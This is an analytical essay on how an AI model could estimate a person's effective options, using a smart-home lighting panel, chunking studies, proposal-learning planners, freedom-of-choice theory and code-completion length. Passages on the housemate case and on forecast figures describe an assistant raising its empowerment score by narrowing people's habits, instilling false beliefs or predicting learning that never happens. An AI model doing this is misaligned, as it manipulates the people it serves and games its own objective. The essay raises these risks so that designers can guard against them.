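But two different people could behave this way. One owner cares only about the scene and gets what they want every time. Another wants an exact setting, finds the variants too much trouble, and gets it one time in eight. If the assistant counts eight goals for the first owner and 64 for the second, both have 3 bits of power, because the second owner always attains eight of the goals and never attains the other 56. Better access to the variants would help only the second owner. So the assistant needs to know whether an abstraction describes what a person wants or is a shortcut they take because choosing is hard.

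### A cost for each option

The figures so far treat all 64 settings alike, but some are surely easier for the owner to reach than others. Ortega and Braun's formula for the cost of making an event certain suggests how to account for this. For an option o in group x, applying the formula once to the group and once within it gives

cost(o) = −c₁ log₂ p(x) − c₂ log₂ p(o|x).

Here p(x) is how often the owner turns to the group by default, and p(o|x) is how often they then choose the option. The coefficients c₁ and c₂ are the utility given up per bit at each level.

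Suppose the owner uses the dinner scene a quarter of the time and chooses one favourite variant on half of those occasions. Selecting the favourite takes 2 bits for the scene and 1 for the variant, or 3 bits in total. The owner uses the storm-watching scene one time in 32, and it has eight equally likely variants, so selecting one of them takes 5 + 3 = 8 bits. If recognising a scene uses 0.2 units of utility per bit and choosing a variant uses 0.5, the favourite uses 0.9 units and the storm setting uses 2.5. Each setting adds one goal to a simple count, but an estimate of effective options should treat them differently.

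If bits count equally for choosing a scene and for choosing a setting within it, and each setting belongs to only one scene, reaching a setting takes as many bits as it would in a single list. Overlapping scenes can increase that number. Suppose the same amber setting appears in the dinner scene and the reading scene. The owner uses each scene a quarter of the time, and the setting is one of eight equally likely variants in both. Its overall default probability is 1/16, which is 4 bits, but reaching it through either scene takes 5 because the owner also has to choose between the two scenes.

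The cost of certainty isn't yet an estimate of what the owner would do, because people often stop short of certainty. One way to get an estimate is to use the two-step choice model to calculate C for each option and then put the results into Heitzig and Potham's formula:

C(o) = p(x|o wanted) × p(o|x, o wanted), and I = log₂ Σ_o C(o)^ζ.

For the eight scenes of eight variants each, an equal penalty per bit for sorting and refining gives the 24% success rate and 1.9 bits in the table. If the penalty for sorting is half that for refining (β = 6 for the scene and 3 for the variant), the owner succeeds 46% of the time and has 3.8 bits. This gain comes from a stated difference in penalties, which an experiment could check, and an assistant could not raise the estimate simply by adding more menus.

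Because of their habits, two people with almost the same power can differ greatly in what they can do. Suppose the owner's default gives 10% probability to each of eight favourite settings and spreads the remaining 20% over the other 56. With one list and β = 3, they pick a favourite correctly 69% of the time when they want it and any other setting 7% of the time. Their power is 2.0 bits, almost the same as the 1.9 bits of an owner with no favourites, but the eight favourites contribute 94% of the sum used to calculate it. This owner succeeds 57% of the time if they want settings about as often as their habits suggest, but 15% of the time if they want all 64 equally often. An assistant would therefore learn more from a list of how hard each setting is to choose than from the total.

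In a sample model of human behaviour, Heitzig and Potham instead assume that a person follows a habit with some fixed probability and otherwise chooses with β as before. The two approaches differ most when the stakes are high. High enough stakes can overcome almost any habit in the information-theoretic model, whereas someone who acts on habit half the time in Heitzig and Potham's model does so however much is at stake. The experiments with familiar keys support the idea that people rely on habitual actions, but they don't show which model an assistant should use.

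### Related estimators

No published estimator appears to combine a two-level model of limited choice with a measure of human empowerment. The survey of related work in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' November 2026 paper doesn't mention one. Researchers have built parts of such an estimator for other purposes.

The oldest of these methods limits how many action sequences an agent can remember. In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv tested it on a simulated agent that had four possible moves on a grid. They grouped sequences with similar results and kept one from each group. In one test, the agent's 64 three-step sequences led to only 16 end points, so it could still reach all of them with room for 16 sequences. When it had room for only 12, it lost the four end points that the most sequences led to. People would probably keep the outcomes they use most, so this method would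 be a poor guide to a person's repertoire.

Grouping steps can help an agent search further ahead. Anthony and colleagues built 15-step sequences in three rounds of five steps, keeping 16 sequences after each round. The agent had to examine 33,792 sequences instead of more than a billion, and it still found routes to distant corners. In *General Self-Motivation and Strategy Identification*, a later paper on game-playing programs, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv grouped sequences into "strategies" when the states that could follow them overlapped.

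*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) comes closer to counting only the options an agent has the resources to carry out. It measures empowerment over a summary of the final state and excludes action sequences that exceed a starting budget. A version for people could set the budget in bits, but it would count each sequence fully or not at all, even if a person manages it half the time.

Heitzig and Potham also sketch a way for an assistant to group goals itself. The assistant has a few buttons and commits to a different policy for each. It starts with one randomly chosen goal per button, finds the policy that serves that goal best, and assigns every other goal to the button whose policy serves it best. It then recalculates each policy for its new group and repeats until the groups stop changing. Goals end up in the same group when the same policy serves them well, much as situations do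 in the rate-distortion models. The sketch assumes that the person always presses the best button, so it leaves out the effort of learning what the buttons do.

An experiment supports the idea of valuing an abstraction by the goals it makes attainable. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, asked 70 people to work out how properties of some flasks affected one another. At each step, people chose to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Finer readings distinguished more values but were noisier. People chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and the more often a person chose medium detail, the more goals they tended to attain (a correlation of 0.24). The best predictor of these choices, among the measures compared, was how much each level of detail would expand a person's ability to model and plan.

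People took about as long to decide at every level of detail, with medians between 7.3 and 7.6 seconds, so they probably didn't choose medium detail because it was easier to process. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that people look for enough detail to reach their goals. It is weaker evidence that abstraction saves effort, because even someone with unlimited attention would have had a reason to avoid the noisy fine readings. The study also measured how people choose their own representations, whereas an assistant estimating someone else's options would first have to find out which representations that person already uses.

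## How could an assistant learn which abstractions a person uses?

An assistant can record every button the owner presses, but the record won't show whether the owner was thinking of a scene, an exact setting or a routine. The assistant has to infer the grouping from the owner's behaviour, but that behaviour also depends on the owner's tastes, habits and surroundings.

### Traces of grouping

People tend to hesitate and make more mistakes when they start a new chunk. Acuna, Wymbs and colleagues (2014), in *Multifaceted aspects of chunking enable robust algorithms*, used this to work out how 17 people had divided up sequences of ten finger presses, which they had practised for about 30 days. They first subtracted the general speed-up that comes with practice, then compared 511 ways of dividing each sequence. If a division is right, the first press of each chunk should be slower and less accurate,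 and presses within a chunk should speed up, slow down and go wrong together. The researchers favoured the divisions that best predicted the data, and assumed that a person's division changes slowly from trial to trial.

As a check, Acuna and colleagues inferred the divisions from errors alone and found that people paused there too. Divisions inferred from pauses also predicted errors. But with practice, the pauses became less distinct, while errors within a chunk became more strongly correlated. An assistant that looked only for pauses would therefore find a routine harder to detect as the owner practised it. The method also needs a lot of data. People had typed each sequence about 2,000 times, and an owner who leaves the house once a day would need more than five years to repeat a routine that often.

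*Chunking as a function of sequence length*, a study of baboons, warns that researchers have no agreed method for identifying chunks and that different methods can find slightly different ones. Finding a chunk also doesn't show that it helps. *Non-parametric Algorithm to Isolate Chunks in Response Sequences* notes that some studies found no correlation between chunking and how well people learned or performed a sequence.

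Repeated sequences are easier to collect because they don't require precise timing. Wu and colleagues describe a model called PARSER, which cuts a stream of items into pieces of random length. A piece gains weight each time it recurs and loses weight through forgetting. Given a record of button presses, a program like this could soon pick out "lamps off, blind down, hall light on". However, the sequence might recur because the switches are in that order on the way to the door, in which case an owner who decides on each step separately would produce the same record.

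Scenes the owner has named and macros they have written are more direct evidence. In the robot-programming experiment, Correa and colleagues found that people who wrote the more common programs finished sooner and needed fewer test runs, so the popular groupings were probably easier to think with. But they caution that a written program may not match the representation a person uses when acting.

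An assistant might also notice that the owner uses the same lighting on a wet Tuesday and a clear Thursday, but this is weak evidence that the owner groups those days together, because one setting may suit both. Stronger evidence comes from choices between equally good actions, where only the grouping gives the owner a reason to prefer one.

### Comparing candidate groupings

Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, created such a choice with an imaginary subway loop of ten stations. In training, 87 people often travelled from station 1 to 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7, which encouraged them to group stations 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. They then planned a trip from 6 to 1. Both directions take five steps, but going through station 5 crosses one boundary between groups and going through station 7 crosses two. Of the 87, 58 set off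 towards station 5.

An assistant could use choices like this to compare candidate groupings. If H is a candidate, Bayes' rule gives

P(H | trips, choices) ∝ P(choices | H) × P(trips | H) × P(H).

The last factor is how plausible the grouping is before any evidence. Tomov and colleagues assign stations to groups one at a time, using the same rule Correa and colleagues used for subroutines. Under this rule, a station is more likely to join a large group than a small one.

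The middle factor reflects the trips a person has had to make. The model gives each destination in the starting station's group a weight of 1 and every other destination a smaller weight. Suppose the smaller weight is 0.2 and a trip can end at any of the other nine stations. If stations 1 and 3 belong to the same group of three, a trip from station 1 has a probability of 1/(2 + 7 × 0.2), or 0.29, of ending at station 3. Without any grouping, the probability is 1/9, or 0.11, so each trip from station 1 to station 3 makes the grouping more plausible.

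Tomov and colleagues used these two factors to model how a traveller discovers groups. An assistant watching the traveller also needs the remaining factor, the probability of the traveller's choices under each grouping. In their simulations, a person follows the grouping's preferred route with probability 0.6 and otherwise chooses at random. With two routes, the person therefore takes the preferred one 80% of the time.

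Suppose the assistant starts with three equally likely candidates: the grouping from training, a rival grouping that favours station 7, and no grouping, which makes either direction equally likely. After one move towards station 5, their probabilities are 53%, 13% and 33%. After five such moves in a row, they are 91%, less than 1% and 9%. The assistant can dismiss the rival quickly, but it needs more evidence to rule out the possibility that the person has no grouping and happened to go the same way each time.

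The assistant would also have to keep updating what it has learned. When Tomov and colleagues gave another 127 people trips that encouraged a rival grouping, these people gradually came to prefer station 7, then switched back after the trips changed.

In a different experiment, Tomov and colleagues removed a station so that the route through 7 was shorter. After training that encouraged the unhelpful grouping, 53 of 78 people still set off towards 5. An assistant that assumed they always took the best route would wrongly conclude that they preferred the longer one.

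### Three reasons for an unused setting

The same mistake is possible with the lights. If the owner almost never uses the storm-watching setting, they may dislike it, they may never think of it, or they may find it too much trouble to choose. Suppose that on stormy evenings they choose it 1% of the time and the reading setting otherwise, with β = 3. Each of these explanations can produce that figure:

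- The owner values the storm setting 1.53 units less than the reading setting and has no default preference between them.
- The owner values it 1 unit more and picks it 95% of the time when it comes to mind, but it comes to mind on only about 1% of stormy evenings.
- The owner values it 1 unit more and knows about it, but their default favours the reading setting by about 2,000 to 1.

The assistant should leave the first owner alone, remind the second, and make the setting easier for the third to choose. More observations of ordinary evenings won't tell it which owner it has. It has to change something, or wait for an evening when the choice matters more:

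| Why the setting goes unused | Ordinary stormy evening | After a reminder | With the stakes doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Never comes to mind | 1% | 95% | 1% |
| Hard to choose | 1% | 1% | 17% |

These figures assume that a reminder only brings the setting to mind, and that higher stakes don't prompt the owner to think of more settings. Real reminders may also make people more likely to accept, which would make the explanations harder to tell apart.

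### Learning from refusals

An assistant that proposes a setting also brings it to mind, which leaves dislike and difficulty as reasons to refuse. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a person who can accept a proposed change or keep things as they are. The probability of acceptance is

σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

ΔV is how much more the person values the proposed state than the present one, and d is the distance between the two states. The function g turns distance into difficulty, ρ sets how heavily that difficulty counts against the proposal, and κ plays the role of β. The formula follows from the default-policy model if a person's default policy makes refusal more likely as the proposed change gets larger. Zhu and colleagues made this assumption because earlier research suggests that people resist large changes and find complex ones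 harder to assess.

With κ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and g(d) = d², the owner accepts a change worth 2 units 82% of the time at distance 1, 50% at distance 2 and 8% at distance 3. They also accept 8% of changes at distance 1 that make things 2 units worse. The assistant therefore can't tell from a single refusal whether the change was bad or was good but hard to evaluate.

Some proposals reveal more than others about ρ, the weight of difficulty. The answer to a very small change hardly depends on ρ, and a person will refuse a very large one almost regardless of it. Zhu and colleagues measure how informative an answer is by its Fisher information, which is

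κ² g(d)² p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of acceptance. They prove that this is highest where p is below one half, provided that difficulty eventually grows faster than value as distance increases. In their illustration, a proposal at distance d is worth d units. Acceptance and refusal are equally likely at distance 2, but the most informative proposal is at a distance of about 3. The person would accept it only about 17% of the time, and the answer carries about three times as much information about ρ as the answer at distance 2.

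This result assumes that the person's preferences are known. An assistant that is unsure what the owner likes can't assume that every refusal means the change was hard to assess, so it would have to compare the owner's answers to changes of different sizes. For example, it could offer the storm setting in a few small steps. An owner who dislikes the setting should still refuse the last step, while one who found the single large change hard to assess may accept it.

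Zhu and colleagues tested a planner called PROSE-PLAN, which looks two proposals ahead and works out what it would learn from each possible answer. In one simulation, a corridor splits into four branches, and the user wants to reach the end of one, but the assistant doesn't know which. It can make five proposals, each at any distance. In the other simulation, the assistant has two proposals to find which of two goals the user prefers. It can propose a goal immediately or first propose a stop on the way to one. The table gives the share of 200 runs that ended at the preferred goal. The corridor simulation used a high weight on difficulty (ρ = 0.30).

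| Planner | Corridor | Two goals |
|---|---|---|
| PROSE-PLAN | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| Two proposals ahead, ignoring what answers would teach | 76.5% | 55.5% |
| One proposal ahead, learning the user's own ρ | 21.5% | 55.0% |
| One proposal ahead, assuming a typical ρ | 20.0% | not tested |
| Random proposals | 9.5% | 42.5% |
| Full knowledge of the user | 99.0% | 99.5% |

In the corridor, learning the individual user's ρ barely helped a planner that looked only one proposal ahead. It kept suggesting the distant ends of branches, and users refused each of its first four proposals more than 90% of the time. PROSE-PLAN suggested closer stops, and users accepted more of them. When difficulty mattered less (ρ = 0.18), PROSE-PLAN did no better than the stronger of the one-step planners.

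Another planner ignored difficulty and treated every refusal as a sign of dislike. It never succeeded, but this is weak evidence that misreading refusals hurts performance, because the planner mostly stayed in the shared corridor and suggested stops that any user would find acceptable.

The second row of the table is the least favorable to PROSE-PLAN. In the corridor, a planner that ignored what it could learn from future answers did much better. Zhu and colleagues explain that this planner still learned a lot from users' actual answers, so planning to learn from them was partly redundant. That would explain a tie, but not PROSE-PLAN's deficit of 25 percentage points. Planning to learn clearly helped only in the two-goal task, which the researchers had designed to reward it. Even there, the average value of the final state rose only from 4.54 to 4.73, because the wrong goal was worth 4 and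 the right one 5.

All the users were simulated, and they answered according to the same formula that the planner used to interpret their answers. The results therefore don't show how the planner would cope with people who refuse for other reasons.

### Whose distance?

In the simulations, distance is the number of steps between two points on a map. Zhu and colleagues expect the right measure to vary by task. In programming, for instance, it might depend on how parts of the code rely on one another. They leave open how an assistant would learn such a measure.

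The person's own groups are a natural candidate. Suppose a dinner setting is on, and the assistant proposes another dinner setting that is worth 1 unit more and changes three lamps. With the same κ, ρ and g as before, the owner accepts 3% of the time if distance is the number of lamps changed, and 73% of the time if it is the number of scene boundaries crossed, which here is zero. These predictions differ enough that a modest number of answers could show which measure fits better. The subway experiments suggest that people count boundaries when they plan a route, but not that boundaries make a proposal harder to evaluate. An owner might even have to look more closely to compare two variants of one scene than to compare two different scenes.

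The test would be circular if the assistant inferred the scenes from the same refusals it was trying to explain, because it could probably find a grouping that fits almost any set of answers. The assistant could more safely infer the groups from named scenes, pauses or choices between equally good routes, then check whether they predict new refusals.

### The price of a wrong model

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, compared assistants trained on different models of the same kind of user. Each assistant had to help someone build a house in Minecraft without seeing the plan. Of the eight models of the human builder, two pursued the goal as well as they could, three imitated recordings of five people, and three combined imitation with planning.

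The two goal-pursuing models did not behave much like people, finishing 96% or more of a house in five minutes while people finished 42%. The best imitation model predicted individual actions most accurately but finished only 17%. The combined model trained on all the recordings predicted actions almost as well and finished 44%. It starts from a default learned from human behaviour and shifts it towards actions with higher rewards, much like the default-policy models.

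Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant on each of the eight models of a person and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained on the goal-pursuing models did worst, and those trained on the combined models seemed to do best. So a wrong model of the person can make an assistant less useful, and comparing how accurately models predict single actions is not enough to pick the right one.

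This comparison used simulated builders. In a separate study with 16 people, Laidlaw and colleagues tested only one of these assistants, trained on a combined model. People needed fewer actions with it than when building alone, and rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. None of the eight models explicitly represented a person's groupings, so the experiment doesn't show how much an assistant would gain by learning them.

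## Should options that fit a person's existing abstractions count as cheaper?

An owner who gives a dinner every week can pick a favourite dinner setting with little thought, while picking a setting for watching a storm may take nearly three times as much effort. Counting the settings within reach gives both the same weight. The alternative is to discount each option by the effort the person needs to choose it, given their current groupings and habits.

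Heitzig and Potham's measure can give less weight to options that are harder to choose, because these have a lower C, the probability that a person gets the option when they want it. With the exponent Heitzig and Potham prefer, each option counts as C², so a setting the person gets half the times they want it counts as a quarter of an option.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues rewrite the resulting power as the logarithm of the number of goals minus a penalty for unreliable success. For an owner who treats the 64 settings as one list, the power is 6 − 4.1 = 1.9 bits. The figures below are worked examples, again with β = 3.

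### Why discount at all?

An estimate that favors options fitting the owner's existing abstractions is better at predicting what the owner will do. All the buttons work, but an assistant that expects the owner to use them equally often will usually be wrong. In the Minecraft experiments, the simulated builders that came closest to people's pace were among those that started from human habits.

A discount also stops an assistant from taking credit for options that nobody can use. Replacing the panel with one that has 4,096 settings doubles raw empowerment. With the discount, though, the owner's power falls from 1.9 bits to −3.4 bits, equivalent to about a tenth of one reliable option, because they now get the setting they want only about one time in 200.

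The other argument comes from welfare economics. Amartya Sen's capability approach, which Heitzig and Potham say inspired their measure, judges how well off people are by what they can do and be, and not just by their income or possessions. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) reports that Sen defines capabilities as people's real freedoms to achieve the "beings and doings" that they value and have reason to value. By this definition, a panel that its owner can't operate is a resource but doesn't yet give them a capability.

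However, the definition also covers things a person has reason to value, which may include things they have never considered. It therefore gives clearer support for discounting settings the owner can't manage than for discounting settings they have never thought of.

### Counting options or counting kinds

Economists have also studied how much freedom a menu of options gives. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that counting the options is the only way to rank menus by freedom of choice that satisfies three plausible axioms. The first axiom is that any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom. The second is that two options offer more freedom than one of them alone. The third is that adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they compare. By this measure, a panel of 64 settings scores 64 and a panel of eight scene buttons scores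 8, regardless of who uses them.

Foster reports an objection from the economist Walter Bossert that the theorem assumes people fully control their choices and never bring about an unwanted option by accident. The discount drops this assumption. Foster also suggests letting an option belong to a menu to some degree between 0 and 1. He conjectures that similar axioms would then lead to a sum in which each option's contribution rises with its degree. Heitzig and Potham's measure has this form, with C as the degree and C² as the contribution, so a discounted count is a graded version of Pattanaik and Xu's count.

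Another problem is that some options are nearly the same. *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* (Garnett 2016) gives Pattanaik and Xu's own example, in which a choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed sorting a menu into as few groups of similar options as possible and counting the groups, as Nehring and Puppe describe in *Diversity*.

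Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, instead give a weight to every attribute that an option might have. The score of a set is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its members has, and each attribute counts only once. For the lights, suppose that belonging to a particular scene has a weight of 1 and being a particular setting has a weight of 0.1. The three measures then give these scores:

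| Measure | Eight reading settings | One setting from each of eight scenes | All 64 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Number of groups | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted attributes | 1.8 | 8.8 | 14.4 |

Garnett argues that variety matters even when a person knows what they like, because they may be mistaken. If someone who prefers the blue car turns out to be wrong, a train is a more useful alternative than a red car. He also imagines a state that permits only heterosexual marriage but prints the licence in many fonts and layouts, so people have many options with very little variety among them. Garnett raises these cases as a challenge to counting options, though he ends up defending a count as one part of the measure.

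The discount and the variety measures can rank options in opposite orders. A ninth dinner setting is easy for the owner to choose but adds only 0.1 to the weighted score, while the first setting of an entirely new scene adds 1.1 but is the hardest kind to choose. An assistant that maximised a discounted count would therefore tend to offer people more of what they already use.

The political philosopher Ian Carter takes a third approach in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). As he explained to Costella in *Grounding Equal Freedom* (2021), he adds up the sets of actions that a person could perform together without anyone preventing them, and he tells actions apart mainly by their physical dimensions. A physically different setting of the lamps is therefore a different option, however the owner thinks of it. Over two evenings, the full panel allows 4,096 pairs of settings and the eight-button panel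 allows 64.

Carter leaves out what the options are worth because he thinks freedom has value in itself. If it does, he argues, people need to be able to say how much freedom they have without first judging the particular things they are free to do. Under his approach, the novice and the expert would presumably be equally free, since nobody is stopping either of them.

But the approach has trouble accounting for variety. Shnayderman (2016), in *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, argues that options are diverse when they differ significantly, and that what counts as significant depends on values. With the lamps, a slight change of warmth and a change from reading light to party light are both physical differences, but the second matters more because of what people use light for.

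### Habits that other people have narrowed

People often come to want less when few options are available to them. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and called such preferences adaptive. Martha Nussbaum has used similar cases to argue that people's present wishes are a poor guide to what they are owed. Both were writing about what people want, whereas the discount concerns what they find easy to choose. But the objection also applies to the discount, because deprivation can affect which options come to mind and how much effort they take.

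Foster describes Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. In one version, she would have preferred civil engineering, but her society considers it unsuitable for women and has removed it from her choices. In another, pressure from a local chieftain distorts her preferences. If an assistant estimated Jill's options from her habits after years of either treatment, it would give engineering almost no weight.

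The lighting panel example illustrates how large the effect might be. Suppose a housemate objected for years whenever the owner used anything except the eight reading settings, and has now moved out. All 64 buttons work, but the owner's default still gives the reading settings a combined probability of 99%. When the owner wants a particular dinner setting, they get it about 0.4% of the time.

This owner has 2.1 bits of power, slightly more than the 1.9 bits of an owner with no habits. The owner gets each reading setting 74% of the time, up from 24%, which more than makes up for losing the other 56 settings. So a defender of the discount can't argue here that a low score records the damage and gives an assistant a reason to repair it.

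An assistant could therefore raise the score by doing what the housemate did. If it trained an owner with no habits to use only 19 settings and forget the rest, the owner's power would rise from 1.9 bits to 2.4, as much as if it had removed the other 45 buttons. Heitzig and Potham warn of a related danger, that an assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when true beliefs would lower the measure.

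This comes from the same preference for reliable goals that favoured short lists. With an exponent of 1 instead of 2, the housemate's influence would have cut the total from 15.5 options to 6.1, but Heitzig and Potham's axioms rule out an exponent of 1.

One fix is to keep assessing the person's options using the habits they had before the assistant arrived. The assistant then gains nothing by narrowing those habits, but it also gets no credit for teaching the person something useful.

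Another approach is to combine the discount with variety by multiplying the weight of each attribute by the probability that the person can get it when they want it. An owner with no habits then scores 7.5 out of 14.4, while the housemate's victim scores 1.8. Narrowing now lowers the score, as it should. This combination resembles Nehring and Puppe's treatment of uncertainty, which considers how likely a set of objects is to include each attribute, but it is not a published measure of human options.

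Someone still has to choose the attributes. An owner who divides lighting into "reading" and "everything else" has only two scenes, so taking the attributes from those groupings would bring back the original problem. The scenes that people use when nobody has restricted them are probably a better source. The attributes also won't always form neatly nested groups, since one amber setting might suit both dinner and reading. Nehring and Puppe (2003) note in *Diversity and dissimilarity in lines and hierarchies* that nested groups are a less natural fit for measuring opportunity than for some other uses.

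Economists have also tried to allow for preferences a person might come to have. Foster describes a ranking on which one menu offers at least as much freedom as another only if its best option is at least as good under every such preference. For the owner, these could include tastes they might have developed without the housemate, and the dinner settings would then matter again. The result depends heavily on which preferences the estimator includes. If the estimator includes only the owner's present preference, a panel with just their favourite button is as good as the full panel. Including every logically possible preference reduces Foster's numerical version of the ranking to counting options.

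### The same panel in different hands

An expert who can recognise a scene with half the novice's effort per bit gets the exact setting 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the novice, and has 3.8 bits of power instead of 1.9. Both have the same lamps and buttons, so it may seem wrong to say that the expert has more options.

Sen treats this kind of difference as a reason to look beyond resources. People vary in their ability to turn resources into things they can do, so equal resources can leave them with unequal capabilities. The objection is stronger against ranking people than against describing them. Carter told Costella that once people have enough ability to count as moral persons, respecting them as equals can require refusing to "look inside" them and assess their abilities. He calls this opacity respect and says it applies between the state and its citizens, but perhaps not everywhere.

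An assistant whose owner has asked it for help is more like a tutor, who can hardly teach without finding out what the pupil knows. The objection from opacity respect would be more serious if a government used the same scores to decide which citizens deserved which options.

Giving experts a higher score doesn't necessarily mean an assistant will help them more. Heitzig and Potham score a group of people as P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power and ξ sets how strongly the score favours people with less power. With ξ = 1, one more bit for the novice raises the group's score by 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the expert. Without the discount for options that fit existing abstractions, both people would have 6 bits and the assistant would have no reason to help the novice first.

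### Costs that fall with practice

Some of the novice's difficulty may disappear after an hour with the panel. In the treasure-chest and subway experiments, people learned new groupings within a single study, and some changed them when the task changed. If an estimator treats the current difficulty as permanent, an assistant using it could hide settings that the owner would soon have mastered.

In the 2025 version of their work, Heitzig and Potham say they want their measure to give the assistant a reason to improve people's thinking. They later write that they intuitively expect the assistant to teach useful skills. Their long-term score could in principle reward this because it includes the power people will have later, but this requires a model in which people's behaviour changes with practice.

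But the long-term score combines present power, future power and the time spent learning in a single number. If the assistant gives little weight to the future, it will not teach. If it gives the future a lot of weight and its model of learning is too optimistic, it will count skills that the owner never acquires.

An estimator could avoid this by reporting two figures, one for the options a person can use now and one for the options they could use after a stated amount of practice. For the novice, this might be "1.9 bits now, 3.8 bits after an hour's practice". The amount of practice has to be stated because almost anyone could learn almost anything with unlimited time, and the second figure would then rise towards the undiscounted 6 bits.

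The owner can then decide whether the practice is worthwhile. In the two-step choice model, learning the scenes raises the novice's success rate by 22 percentage points, but extra thinking offsets much of the benefit, leaving a net gain of about 0.05 units of utility per choice. If an hour's practice is as bad as losing 5 units, the owner needs about 95 choices to make up for it. At one choice per evening, that takes roughly three months, so the practice isn't worthwhile for a guest staying only a weekend.

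### Three ways of counting, four people

The housemate case needs two versions because moving out and staying have different effects. In the second version, the housemate still lives there and has locked every setting except the eight for reading. The learning times in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the report would work. The person whose housemate has left needs longer than the novice because they must overcome a habit as well as learn scenes.

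| Person | No discount | Full discount | Two figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 6.0 bits | 1.9 bits | 1.9 now, 3.8 after one hour |
| Expert | 6.0 bits | 3.8 bits | 3.8 now, with no practice needed |
| Housemate gone, habit remains | 6.0 bits | 2.1 bits | 2.1 now, 3.8 after four hours |
| Housemate still locks 56 settings | 3.0 bits | 2.1 bits | 2.1 now, 2.1 after learning the scenes |

Telling all four people apart takes both figures, the one with no discount and the one with a full discount. With no discount, the first three people look identical, so an assistant would see no reason to teach any of them. A full discount makes the last two look identical, although one needs practice and the other needs a key.

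The difference between the last two people matches a distinction in political philosophy. *Freedom Without Trimmings* (Carter, 2022) discusses Matthew Kramer's view that a person is free to do what they are able to do, and unfree to do what other people prevent them from doing. If they can't do something but nobody has prevented them, they are merely unable to do it. The novice is merely unable to pick the right setting reliably, while the person with the locked panel is unfree. The person whose housemate has left is harder to classify, because nobody is preventing them now but somebody else caused the difficulty.

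Carter complained to Costella that much of the formal work on freedom of choice tends to treat freedom as having a menu, without considering what opens or closes an option. The complaint applies here too, because two figures in bits don't show what opens or closes an option. An assistant could take them as a sign that practice would help one person and not the other, but it would need to record the housemate's lock separately to know what would help instead.

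The second figure is also a forecast, so an assistant rewarded for it could predict a lot of learning that never happens. A designer could reduce this risk by giving credit only after owners had shown, in unprompted choices, that they could reach the new settings. The first figure can predict what an owner will do tonight without this safeguard. But using it as a target would still reward the assistant for narrowing people's habits, unless the designer also measured the variety of settings they could reach.

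## Do macros and longer suggestions widen what a person can do?

A macro only combines existing actions, so a person could already get the same result by taking the steps one at a time. It can still widen their effective options if the separate steps would take more time or attention than the person has.

### Counting decisions instead of steps

Suppose the lights have a remote control with four buttons, and every sequence of presses gives a different setting. Two presses allow 4 × 4 = 16 outcomes, or 4 bits of empowerment. An assistant then adds 12 macros, each standing for a sequence of presses. The owner now has 16 commands, so two decisions allow up to 256 outcomes, or 8 bits.

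Four presses still allow 256 outcomes, the same number as before the assistant added the macros. For two decisions, 256 is an upper limit, because different pairs of commands can produce the same sequence. If every macro is two presses long, two decisions give at most 224 different sequences.

The macros also make each decision harder, because the owner has to process 4 bits instead of 2. Reaching one of 256 outcomes takes 8 bits in total, whether the owner makes two decisions with the macros or four without them.

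Allowing for mistakes shows who gains. The table uses Heitzig and Potham's measure of power with β = 3, treats each decision as a task of its own, and assumes that all the outcomes are different:

| Decisions | Commands to choose from | Outcomes | Gets the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, without macros | 4 | 16 | 76% | 3.2 bits |
| Two, with macros | 16 | 256 | 33% | 4.8 bits |
| Four, without macros | 4 | 256 | 57% | 6.4 bits |

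Macros give an owner more power when there is time for only two decisions, although the owner gets what they want less often. An owner with time for four decisions does better without macros, unless their total attention is fixed. In that case, the two ways of reaching 256 outcomes are equally hard.

Familiarity can determine whether a macro helps. An owner who already uses one of the macros half the time needs only 1 bit to choose it, while choosing the sequence it replaces press by press would take at least 4 bits. The owner probably already treated that sequence as a single chunk before it had a button, whereas unfamiliar macros mostly make the list longer.

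### Stopping where the text gets hard to predict

When a coding assistant suggests the next few lines, the programmer can add them all with one keypress. The suggestion is then a macro that the assistant has written on the spot, and the difficulty is deciding how long it should be. A suggestion that is too short saves little typing, while one that is too long includes choices that the programmer should have made and now has to find and fix.

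Empower, the training method that Ellis and colleagues developed, sets the length by how predictable the text is. It cuts a finished program at a random point and looks at what came next. A language model estimates how likely that continuation was, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The method keeps the longest stretch of i tokens for which

−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η,

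where π̂ is the model's probability for the whole stretch and η is a threshold that the researchers choose. The assistant then learns to write that stretch and stop. With η = 0.32, the stretch must have a probability of more than about 80%. With η = 4, it needs only more than 1 in 16. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the stricter threshold would allow two tokens and the looser one 26.

The claimed link to empowerment starts from effective empowerment, here the information that the programmer's next token carries about the later text. This can't exceed the uncertainty about the token itself:

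I(next; later | so far) = H(next | so far) − H(next | later, so far) ≤ H(next | so far).

Writing predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence over what follows. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the assistant should write the predictable text and leave the rest to the programmer.

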